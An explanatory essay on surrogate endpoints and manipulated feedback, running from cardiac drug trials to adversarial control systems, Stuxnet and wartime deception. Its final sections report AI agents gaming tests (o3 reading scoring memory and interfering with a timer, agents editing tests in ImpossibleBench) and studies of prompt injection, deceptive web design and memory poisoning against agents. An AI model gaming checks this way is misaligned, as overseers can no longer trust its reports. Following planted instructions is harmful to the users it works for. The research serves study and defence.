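A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters, usually how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live. For example, a trial may measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumour shrinkage instead of survival. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

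Surrogates make trials much shorter and smaller. Suppose a drug lowers the share of patients who die within five years from 10% to 8%. A trial needs to follow about 3,200 patients in each group for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If the same drug lowers blood pressure by 5 units, and patients' readings typically vary by 15 units, about 140 patients in each group are enough, and the trial can finish within weeks.

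### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs could suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. Manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide, two of these drugs (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

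The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute decided to test whether suppressing the beats prevented deaths. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a registry record, a pilot study of 500 patients had shown that doctors could adjust the doses successfully but was too small to show any effect on deaths. The full trial began in June 1987 and worked as follows:

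1. Doctors recruited people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none.
2. Each patient took encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, while a portable recorder counted the beats. The doctors adjusted the treatment to find one that suppressed them.
3. Patients whose beats a drug suppressed went on to the main trial. By March 1989, this was 1,727 of 2,309 patients.
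4. The trial assigned these patients at random to keep taking the drug or to take a placebo, without telling them or their doctors which.

The second step, closed-loop execution, worked in three-quarters of patients. The table shows the results from the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
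| Deaths and cardiac arrests from irregular rhythm | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The trial's safety board saw these figures on 11 April 1989, and the investigators stopped both drugs that month. More complete records later showed 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The trial continued with moricizine but stopped early, in August 1991, because too many patients had died in their first two weeks on the drug (American College of Cardiology, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II*, 2010).

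Other early measurements would not have revealed the harm. Patients who took encainide or flecainide were no more likely than the placebo group to faint, develop heart failure or have another heart attack that they survived. The excess was almost entirely in deaths, and the researchers could not explain it. Without a placebo group, a doctor treating a few dozen patients would have seen steadier heartbeats and perhaps one or two extra deaths, and could not have linked those deaths to the drugs because deaths are common after a heart attack anyway.

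Nobody knows how many people the drugs killed outside the trial. If all 200,000 users had faced the trial's excess risk, the drugs would have killed about 9,400 of them in ten months. That estimate is probably too high, because some users had never had a heart attack. Doctors may since have become too cautious. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that they wrongly applied the result to patients with heart conditions that the trial did not cover.

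### How a good predictor can be a bad guide

Extra beats predicted death, and so did a patient's response to the drugs. Across the original trial and its sequel, patients whose beats were easy to suppress had 41% fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from irregular rhythm than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. The difference was still 34% after researchers adjusted for age, previous heart disease and other risks. This was probably because patients with healthier hearts both respond better to the drugs and survive longer, but a doctor who compared the two groups could easily have concluded that suppression was saving lives.

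*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions, proposed by the statistician Tyler VanderWeele, for judging whether a surrogate might mislead:

- Could the treatment harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate?
- Could something else, such as the health of the heart, affect both the surrogate and the outcome?
- Could the treatment improve the surrogate in some people, while the surrogate matters for the survival of others?

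### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate can replace the true outcome in a trial. Let $T$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the outcome. The usual test has four conditions:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome: $P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S)$.

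The fourth condition is the most demanding. If two groups of patients have equally steady heartbeats but the group on the drug dies at a higher rate, either the drug has an effect that the heartbeats don't reflect or the groups differ in some other way. To check this condition, researchers need to know how many patients died with and without the treatment, which is the information the surrogate was meant to replace. A drug that works differently may need a new check.

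Meeting the conditions doesn't prove that improving the surrogate improves the outcome. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the conditions ignore causes that the surrogate and the outcome share. Comparing patients who happen to have the same heart rhythm is different from setting everyone's rhythm to the same value in an experiment.

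### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate helps patients on average, yet the treatment harms them on average. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives an invented example of a heart drug whose whole effect passes through the surrogate, so there is no hidden side effect.

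| | Group A (30% of patients) | Group B (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rhythm without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Steady rhythm with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival if the rhythm is steady | 98% | 99% |
| Survival if the rhythm is irregular | 0% | 98% |

The drug raises the share of patients with a steady rhythm from 31% to 93%. Survival would be 30 percentage points higher if every patient had a steady rhythm than if every patient had an irregular one. But the drug lowers survival from 97.4% to 92.5%, because it mostly steadies hearts in group B, where rhythm has little effect on survival, and disturbs some in group A, where rhythm is vital to survival.

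*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Patients with better surrogate values must not do worse, the treatment must not lower the chance of reaching any given surrogate value, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated patients with the same value. The example fails the last condition. Among patients with an irregular rhythm, 97% survive without the drug and about 10% survive with it. This is because nearly all patients who still have an irregular rhythm on the drug belong to group A.

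Yin and colleagues look for a test that doesn't require waiting for deaths in the treated group. If the treatment acts only through the surrogate, a large enough benefit from improving the surrogate rules out the paradox. The size required depends on how often the surrogate improves in the new trial and on how untreated patients fared in an earlier one. In the example, the benefit would have to exceed 37 points, so the actual benefit of 30 points is too small to rule out the paradox. The test would not protect against a drug with a separate harmful effect, although they extend their method to such cases.

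### Evidence from patients and evidence from trials

A surrogate can be associated with the outcome at two levels. At the patient level, people with better surrogate values have better outcomes. At the trial level, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Researchers can check the patient-level association in any group of patients, but to check the trial-level association they need many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) use breast cancer to show how different the two associations can be.

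Surgeons sometimes find no remaining cancer in patients who had drug treatment before surgery. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the hazard of relapse or death for these patients was 0.44 times that of the others. But differences between the trials in how many patients had no remaining cancer explained only 3% of the variation in how well the treatments prevented relapse and death ($R^2 = 0.03$). The surgical finding therefore helped predict a patient's outcome but gave almost no help in choosing between treatments.

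Among patients who had drug treatment after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, the time until relapse or death was a good surrogate for survival at both levels, with a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.85. It took about six years for 20% of patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20% to die, so using this surrogate could halve the length of a trial.

A surrogate can also weaken over time. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until the disease got worse had a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.98 when doctors had few further treatments to offer, but 0.46 in a later analysis with more recent trials. This may be partly because doctors use the surrogate as feedback. If a patient's tumour grows, the doctor switches to another drug, and if that drug works, the patient may live as long as someone whose first treatment was good. Buyse and colleagues point out that this can hide the link between surrogate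 and survival even when the surrogate is perfect. In such cases the trial-level association is weak partly because changing treatment in response to feedback works.

### When more correction makes things worse

Suppose 10% of heart patients die in a year without treatment. At full dose, a drug removes all their extra beats, which prevents 2 deaths per 100 patients, but it causes 5 more by another route. If both effects are proportional to the dose $x$, from 0 to 1, the death rate in per cent is

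$$D(x) = 10 - 2x + 5x = 10 + 3x.$$

A doctor who can see only the beats raises the dose at every visit by enough to halve the remaining beats. The table shows the yearly death rate for a patient who stays on the dose reached.

| Visits so far | Extra beats removed | Death rate expected from the beats | Actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 8.5% | 12.3% |
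| 4 | 94% | 8.1% | 12.8% |
| 12 | almost 100% | 8.0% | 13.0% |

A doctor who sees patients every month and adjusts their drug dose to suppress extra heartbeats brings them to the most dangerous dose within a few months, while a careless doctor who sees them once a year does less harm. Measuring the extra beats more accurately would not help either, because it would not detect the harm the drug causes in another way.

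Following the signal would be safer in moderation if the harm grew faster than the benefit. With a harm of $5x^2$ instead of $5x$, the death rate falls slightly, to 9.8%, at a fifth of the full dose, then rises to 13% at the full dose. The doctor would see good results at first and have reason to keep raising the dose. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

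The ACCORD trial of blood sugar control, published in 2008, is an example of intensive correction doing harm. It assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes to either a normal blood sugar target or a more relaxed one. Patients with the stricter target saw their doctors more often, and the doctors changed their treatment until their readings fell. Their blood sugar dropped much lower, but 257 of them died, compared with 203 in the other group, and the investigators ended the intensive treatment early. The stricter group had fewer non-fatal heart attacks, however, and the trial couldn't separate the effect of the target from the effect of the drugs needed to reach it.

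### Surrogates that have served well

The best-known successful surrogate endpoint is viral load, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. An earlier surrogate for HIV was the count of CD4 cells, the white blood cells that the virus destroys. In the Concorde trial of 1,749 people without symptoms, those who started the drug zidovudine immediately kept higher CD4 counts than those who waited. Yet after three years, 92% of those who started immediately were alive, compared with 94% of those who waited.

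Researchers then examined viral load in trials with a total of more than 5,000 patients. Larger and longer reductions were associated with less progression to AIDS and death, across different drugs and stages of the disease. From 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved towards accepting lasting suppression of the virus as grounds for full approval. Viral load also had a biological advantage, because the virus causes the disease and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying. It is also a good guide in everyday care, where a doctor who sees it rising can check whether the patient is taking the drugs or change them.

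There is even more evidence for blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* recommends that researchers show an association at both the patient level and the trial level, and gives blood pressure as an example supported by randomised trials. A 2016 analysis by Ettehad and colleagues combined 123 trials with about 614,000 participants. Each 10 mmHg reduction lowered the risk of major heart disease and stroke by about 20% and the risk of death by 13%.

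Blood pressure doesn't measure everything a drug does. In ALLHAT, a large American trial, patients on doxazosin developed heart failure about twice as often as patients on an older drug, although their average blood pressure was only 2 to 3 mmHg higher. The investigators stopped the doxazosin part of the trial in 2000. Trials of many drugs can justify trusting a surrogate for the next similar drug, but a drug that works in a new way may have effects that none of those trials covered.

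### How often accelerated approvals work out

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. Most of these accelerated approvals have been for cancer drugs, so their later record shows how often a promising surrogate led to a real benefit.

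Liu and colleagues followed 46 uses of cancer drugs, approved from 2013 to 2017, for more than five years. The ASCO Post's *Fewer than half of accelerated approval drugs demonstrated benefit within 5 years* reports that 43% were shown to improve survival or quality of life. 41% were not, and 15% still had no results, according to Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024). When the FDA converted accelerated approvals to regular ones, it again relied on surrogate endpoints in 60% of its decisions.

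Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, examined 90 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. By November 2024, the FDA had converted 51 to regular approval, and the manufacturers or the FDA had withdrawn 16. Trials had shown longer survival for 27 (30%) and no survival benefit for 30. The effect on survival was unknown for the other 33. Survival is a stricter standard than the one Liu and colleagues used, because a drug that improves quality of life without lengthening life counts as a failure.

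Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, about 76,000 extra years of life, with three uses accounting for 68% of the total. Patients would have lost those years if access had waited for proof, so a surrogate that is often wrong can still be worth acting on if the successes are large and someone checks the outcome afterwards.

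Confirmatory trials tend to take longest for the least beneficial drugs, where checking matters most. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* studied 102 uses that the FDA eventually converted to full approval and found that the most beneficial drugs finished their confirmatory trials soonest. For breast cancer, Naci and colleagues found that uses without a survival benefit took an average of 36 months to reach conversion or withdrawal, compared with 16 months for those with one. A long wait for results is therefore a bad sign. However, AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that the time to withdraw a drug without a benefit fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over the period Liu and colleagues studied.

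New rules aim to have the true outcome measured sooner. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* reports that some manufacturers had not enrolled any patients in the confirmatory trial a year after approval. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to require that the trial be under way before it approves the drug. The FDA issued draft guidance on accelerated approval in 2024 and on the meaning of "underway" in January 2025, but the 2024 guidance was still not final in May 2026, according to Clinical Leader (2026). In another draft, issued in 2026, the FDA goes further by preferring direct clinical outcomes "when feasible" and treating surrogates as an alternative, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA issues revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026).

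### Combining several early outcomes

If one early measurement misses part of a treatment's effect, several together may miss less. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang developed this idea in 2019 as the surrogate index. For a job-training programme whose effect on employment over nine years is the question, it works as follows:

1. Researchers take a set of people whose early and long-term employment they already know.
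2. From these records, they estimate the expected long-term outcome for each combination of early outcomes $S$ and background characteristics $X$. This prediction is the index, $h(S,X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, X]$.
3. They run a new randomised experiment, wait only for the early outcomes and calculate the index for each participant.
4. They estimate the long-term effect as the difference in the average index between the two groups:

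$$\hat{\tau} = \mathbb{E}[h(S,X) \mid T=1] - \mathbb{E}[h(S,X) \mid T=0].$$

The method depends on three assumptions. The experiment must assign the treatment fairly. The treatment must affect the long-term outcome only in ways that the early outcomes reflect, which is Prentice's fourth condition applied to the early outcomes as a set. The link between early and long-term outcomes must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment.

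Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on a Californian job-training experiment with nine years of results. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the average effect over all nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. A 2023 study of 200 experiments at Netflix found that an index based on 14 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion as 63 days about 95% of the time. But the index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day data would have led the company to adopt. High overall agreement is easier to reach when many of the changes tested have little effect.

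In the invented heart example, an index that included a measure of the second route could predict the 3 extra deaths per 100 patients. Deaths in the real trial were harder to predict, because the non-fatal events that its doctors recorded did not predict them. A company with a ten-year strategy could combine sales, customer loyalty and staff turnover into an index, but it would need old records from many firms whose ten-year results are known, and the relationship between early figures and later results would have to be the same today as it was then.

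### Automated tests as surrogates for good software

For a coding agent, passing a project's automated tests is a surrogate for writing a change that its maintainers would accept. METR published a comparison of the two in March 2026. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, reviewed 296 changes by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, for reasons that included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to solve the problem.

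To account for inconsistent reviewing, METR had the same maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. They accepted 68% of them. After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their test score. A human programmer would normally see the reviewer's objections and revise the work, but the agents had no chance to do so. The study therefore measures how far tests alone can guide an agent, not how well it would do if it also had a maintainer's comments.

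An earlier METR study suggests that the missing work is often small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 programming tasks, and none of its solutions was ready to use. But METR estimated that a person could make a passing solution acceptable in 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an expert would need for the whole task. The remaining faults were often in documentation, formatting and the agent's own tests, which the project's tests did not check.

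The distinction between patient-level and trial-level evidence applies here too. Among programs written by people who are trying to solve the problem, those that pass more tests are usually better. But training an agent to pass more tests may not improve its programs equally, because it may also learn ways to pass without solving the problem.

METR found such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 in 2025. When o3 had to make a program run faster, it searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, returned that answer and interfered with the timer. It cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks but in under 1% on a larger set of mostly software tasks. This may be partly because, in the first set, o3 could see how the software calculated its score.

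*ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, measured cheating by changing tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions, such as by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. In one version based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. In another, its pass rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could stop and report the conflict to a person. Much of the cheating therefore came from having no accepted way to say that the task was impossible. GPT-5 is several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

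Hiding the tests from the agent reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also hurt performance on ordinary tasks and prevented the agent from using the tests to find its honest mistakes. Letting the agent read the tests but not change them kept more of the useful feedback, though the agent could still write code that satisfied only those tests.

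## Adversaries who block, delay or falsify feedback

In war, crime and politics, someone may deliberately cause the errors in an agent's feedback. Random errors tend to cancel out. If a ship's crew averages 100 position readings, each with a random error of about 100 metres, the average is off by only about 10 metres. But if an opponent shifts every reading 100 metres east, the average is off by 100 metres, however many readings the crew takes.

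An opponent can also choose when to interfere. When measurements go missing at random, long gaps are rare. An opponent who can block 40% of measurements can block ten in a row out of every 25, and an error that doubles at every step will grow about a thousandfold during each gap. Similarly, a check that catches 99% of accidental faults may catch none of the faults an opponent introduces, if the opponent knows which ones it misses.

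### Blocking feedback

In a denial-of-service attack, an opponent stops messages from getting through. De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, work out how much blocking a control system can survive. In their model, sensor readings and commands travel over a network, and while the opponent blocks it, the machine keeps following the last command it received. The opponent may choose any pattern of interruptions, limited only in how often they begin on average and how much of the time they take up.

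Suppose a measure of the deviation shrinks at a rate of at least $\omega_1$ while the network works and grows at a rate of at most $\omega_2$ while it is blocked. If the opponent blocks a share $f$ of the time, the growth cannot outweigh the shrinkage as long as $f\omega_2 < (1-f)\omega_1$, or $f < \omega_1/(\omega_1+\omega_2)$. Each interruption also does some harm after it ends, because the machine follows an outdated command until the next attempt to communicate. If attempts during an attack are at most $\Delta$ apart, and interruptions begin once every $\tau_D$ on average, the condition becomes

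$$f + \frac{\Delta}{\tau_D} < \frac{\omega_1}{\omega_1+\omega_2}.$$

Many brief interruptions can therefore be as harmful as a few long ones. If the deviation grows four times as fast during an interruption as it shrinks otherwise, the right-hand side is 20%. Trying to reconnect more often reduces $\Delta$, so the system can tolerate more interruptions.

The condition guarantees stability but is very conservative. For one unstable system, De Persis and Tesi could guarantee stability only if the opponent blocked no more than about 3% of communication, yet the system remained stable in a simulation where communication was interrupted about 42% of the time. Those interruptions were random, however, so 42% may not be safe against an opponent who times them well.

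A controller can tolerate far more blocking if it uses a model to fill in for missing measurements. Feng, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2018) recount in *Data Rates for Stabilizing Control under Denial-of-Service Attacks* that the right-hand side of the condition then rises to 1, which allows almost anything short of a complete blockage. This requires a good model and a controller next to the machine, so that the opponent can block the readings but not the commands. The network also needs enough capacity. If the left-hand side of the condition is 0.9, their guarantee requires each message to carry ten times as much information as it would without an attack.

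Stability here means only that the deviation doesn't grow without limit. A long interruption can still allow a large deviation.

Excalibur artillery shells steer towards their targets using satellite navigation signals, which an adversary can block. In 2024 The Washington Post reported Ukrainian assessments that fewer than 10% of the shells were hitting their targets after Russian forces learned to jam the signals. The shells also had motion sensors for estimating their position, but these evidently did not make up for the lost signals.

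### Acting before the opponent can respond

An opponent can exploit a delay without causing it. Random disturbances of typical size $\sigma$ partly cancel over a delay of $\tau$ steps, leaving a typical deviation of at least $\sigma\sqrt{\tau+1}$. An opponent who can push the system by up to $w$ at each step can push in the same direction every time, producing a deviation of $(\tau+1)w$. With a delay of 15 steps, the typical random deviation is at least $4\sigma$, while the deliberate deviation can reach $16w$.

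John Boyd, a US Air Force officer, built a theory of conflict on this kind of advantage. He described each side as repeatedly observing, orienting itself, deciding and acting, a cycle called the OODA loop. A side that goes through the loop faster changes the situation before the other can respond, so the slower side keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed.

A simple model shows the appeal of the idea and a gap in it. An army attacks through one of two mountain passes and switches to the other every $m$ days. The defenders always stand where the attackers were $d$ days earlier. If $d$ is no more than $m$, the defenders are at the right pass a fraction $1-d/m$ of the time. With a delay of two days, they are right 75% of the time if the attackers switch every eight days, half the time if they switch every four, and never if they switch every two. Defenders who ignored all reports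 and stayed at one pass would be right half the time.

But if the attackers speed up further and switch every day, the same defenders will be in the right place every time, because the attackers return to each pass after two days. The attackers therefore have to be unpredictable as well as fast. If they choose a pass at random each morning, the defenders will be right half the time, whatever their delay. Boyd's later work also emphasised confusing the enemy, though popular versions of his theory often reduce it to speed.

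Boyd's evidence came largely from history. In the Korean War, American pilots shot down many more MiG-15s than they lost F-86s, although the MiG could climb faster. Boyd thought the F-86 won because its pilots could see more from the cockpit and change manoeuvres more quickly. But the US Air Force's claimed ten-to-one ratio was probably too high, and many American pilots were better trained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed. Boyd also admired German manoeuvres in the Second World War. The military historian Stephen Robinson argued in 2021 that this part of the theory relied on misleading accounts by German generals. Critics add that the theory is hard to test, because after any battle people can say the winner had the faster loop. Germany acted faster than the Soviet Union in 1941 and still lost the war, because the Soviet Union had the space and reserves to survive its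 early mistakes.

### False data that pass the checks

A power grid's control centre estimates the state of the whole network from the readings of hundreds of meters. There are more meters than unknown quantities, so a faulty reading will usually disagree with the others. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011, expanded from a 2009 paper) showed that an attacker can falsify readings without causing any such disagreement.

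In their model, the readings $z$ depend on the state $x$ through $z = Hx + e$, where the matrix $H$ describes the network and $e$ is measurement error. The control centre finds the estimate $\hat{x}$ that fits the readings best, then raises an alarm if the mismatch $\lVert z - H\hat{x}\rVert$ is too large. Now suppose an opponent adds $Hc$ to the readings, where $c$ is any error the opponent wants to plant. The false readings are what the meters would have shown if the state had been $x+c$, so the best estimate moves to $\hat{x}+c$. The mismatch becomes

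$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x}+c) = z - H\hat{x},$$

which is the same as before. If the true readings raised no alarm, neither will the false ones.

A firm with two warehouses could face the same problem. It receives a stock count from each and a separate figure for the total, and the true figures are 50, 30 and 80. If a thief changes only the first count to 60, the figures don't add up. If the thief also changes the total to 90, the figures are consistent and the firm will believe it has ten more items than it does.

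In simulations of a power network with 1,122 meters, changing ten readings was enough in most cases to introduce a chosen error in one quantity. Liu and colleagues point out that a real attack would be much harder, because the attacker would need to know the network's current layout, which changes often, and be able to alter readings from protected sites. Experienced staff might also notice that something was wrong. The result assumes a linear approximation that becomes less accurate for large networks.

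### Why half the sensors is the limit

Suppose four thermometers measure the temperature of a tank, and an opponent may have corrupted any two of them. Two show 20 degrees and two show 30. Either pair could be false, so no calculation can determine the true temperature from these readings. With a fifth thermometer, and still at most two corrupted, the true temperature would be the one shown by at least three thermometers.

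Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extend this argument to systems that change over time and sensors that measure different things. Suppose two starting states would produce different readings on only $2q$ sensors. An opponent who controls $q of these can make them show what they would have shown in the other state. Half of the $2q$ sensors then match one state and half match the other, so either could be the true state with exactly $q$ sensors corrupted. Recovering the true state despite $q$ corrupted sensors therefore requires any two starting states to produce different readings on more than $2q$ sensors. With $p$ sensors in total, this requires $q$ to be below $p/2$.

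For almost all linear systems, recovery is possible up to this limit. Observing for longer doesn't raise the limit, because $n$ steps are enough to learn everything the sensors can reveal about a system with $n$ variables. The result assumes that the opponent controls the same sensors throughout and can make them show anything. Outside knowledge can help, for example by ruling out one of the two possible temperatures as physically impossible. Finding the corrupted sensors in a large system can take too much computation, though faster methods work in some cases.

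Detecting a falsehood is easier than correcting it. In the warehouse example, two figures depend on the stock in the first warehouse, its own count and the total. An opponent who falsifies one of them creates a contradiction, although the firm can't tell which figure is wrong. Falsifying both in a coordinated way avoids the contradiction. Many sensors therefore offer little protection if only a few of them depend on the quantity the opponent wants to falsify.

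### Normal readings at Natanz

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, attacked the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. An early version raised the gas pressure inside them. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), it first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and then replayed them in a loop during the attack. The operators' screens and the automatic alarms both received the recording, so the feedback arrived on time and looked plausible but did not reflect the actual conditions in the centrifuges.

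A later version changed the speed of the centrifuges. Langner found that it also stopped the readings from updating, contrary to many accounts, which say that it replayed recorded readings. Since the speed was normally constant, a frozen value looked normal. Staff might still have heard dozens of centrifuges slowing down and speeding up together, but people in the hall wore ear protection.

Langner argues that the attackers avoided destroying hundreds of Iran's centrifuges at once because engineers would have found the cause. The centrifuges already broke often, so engineers would have taken extra breakages for the same familiar problem and looked for faults in the machines.

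How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of those installed, whereas normal failures could reach 10% in a whole year. They consider Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation, since badly made parts might also have caused the failures. Enriched uranium production rose over the same months but stayed well below the centrifuges' theoretical capacity.

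### True reports that gave a false picture

From June 1944, Germany fired V-1 flying bombs at London and relied partly on spies in Britain to learn where the bombs landed. The spies were working for the British. If their reports suggested that the bombs were flying too far, the Germans would shorten the range and more bombs would fall south of the crowded centre.

Inventing impacts was risky because the Germans might find out whether a well-known building had really been hit. *Doodlebug Summer* (telescoper, 2014), a blog post, describes a subtler plan in which the double agent Garbo would mislead the Germans by reporting only real impacts to the north-west of London. *London Under Attack* (LSE, 2016) explains that this plan would also preserve the agents' reputation for later use. The chiefs of staff supported it, but ministers refused to authorise a plan that would send more bombs to parts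 of south London. The British nevertheless continued to send misleading reports in some form.

Sir John Masterman, who ran the double agents, later said that the deception had saved many thousands of lives, according to *Did MI5 Make More Flying Bombs Land on Putney?*, a local news article. The best evidence that the deception had an effect involves radio transmitters that the Germans had fitted to some of the bombs. These showed that the bombs were falling short, but the German commander, Max Wachtel, reportedly decided that the transmitters must be faulty because their readings contradicted the trusted spies' reports. By a later estimate, casualties might have been at least 50% higher if Wachtel had believed the transmitters.

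That estimate depends on guessing how, and how accurately, the Germans would otherwise have changed their aim. About 2,420 V-1s hit the London area, and their average position was within 3.5 km of the centre of the County of London. The deception therefore can't have moved the attack far from the city, but with so many bombs even a small shift could have mattered. Masterman's claim is plausible, but the number of lives saved is unknown.

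### Inflated harvests in the Great Leap Forward

During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, the government received false feedback from its own officials. Local officials won praise for reporting record harvests and risked punishment as opponents of the campaign for reporting ordinary ones. Each level of government added up exaggerated figures from the level below and had reasons to exaggerate further. The government first put the 1958 grain harvest at 375 million tonnes, but the accepted figure today is about 200 million.

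The state used such figures to decide how much grain to take. If it took a quarter of the reported harvest, a village that grew 100 tonnes would keep 75 if it reported accurately, but only 50 if it reported 200. A village that had reported a large harvest would also have trouble explaining why it couldn't deliver. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, and the state took roughly 40% of it. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to more than 50 million.

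More frequent reports would not have helped, because every report came from someone with the same incentive. This made the reports from thousands of counties closer to one source than to thousands of independent ones. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy and lost his post, which gave other officials another reason to stay silent. False figures were only one cause. Historians disagree about how much the leaders knew, but the state kept taking grain after some reports of hunger had reached them.

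### How AI agents handle manipulated feedback

An AI agent that works on the web reads pages and tool results that strangers may have written. *Harness Matters* (2026) identifies two main practical risks for such agents. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a page, hoping the agent will follow them. In deceptive design, a page's layout steers the agent towards a choice the user didn't want, such as a more expensive product.

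*AgentPerturb* (2026) corrupted parts of the information that agents received, but the errors were not chosen to serve an opponent's aim. Even so, performance fell, and agents often passed on altered information without noticing. When they did succeed, they could need much more computation.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) built WebDecept, a tool that adds seven kinds of deceptive design to shopping sites. The agents they tested were highly susceptible to several of these, and instructions to be careful often did not protect them. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) compared defences on WebDecept and on TrickyArena, a second set of tasks. In each cell of the table, the first figure is how often the deception succeeded and the second is how often the agent completed the user's task.

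| Defence | TrickyArena, one deceptive feature | TrickyArena, several features | WebDecept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% / 80.7% | 54.4% / 66.2% | 37.5% / 47.6% |
| Guardrail | 27.3% / 80.7% | 47.1% / 70.6% | 12.4% / 35.2% |
| DUDE-S2 | 34.1% / 86.4% | 64.7% / 70.6% | 35.9% / 55.6% |

An agent that completes more tasks is not always harder to fool. On WebDecept, Guardrail cut successful deceptions by two-thirds, but the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks. DUDE-S2 helped agents finish more tasks in all three tests, but deceptions succeeded more often in two of them. Some differences on TrickyArena amount to only a few cases, since it has 88 tasks with one deceptive feature and 68 with several.

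*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) distinguished false information from traps, which are sets of links or results that lead an agent in circles. In more than 11,000 runs with five leading agents, most agents fell into a trap nearly every time and wasted half their allowed steps. The few that resisted false information still fell into traps at high rates. A trap works more like delay than falsification, because it uses up the agent's time even if the agent believes nothing false. The agents also rejected true claims twice as often when the wording was cautious as when it was confident.

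False information can do harm long after it arrives. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) planted false values in information that agents had stored. Across seven models, agents then completed the affected task correctly in only 29.1% of runs, ranging from 19.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 43.0% for GPT-5.4. In a separate test with Qwen3.5-Plus, a false value in a stored skill misled the agent 68.5% of the time after one interaction and 63.1% after 20. An agent that rereads its own notes may treat the false value as already checked.

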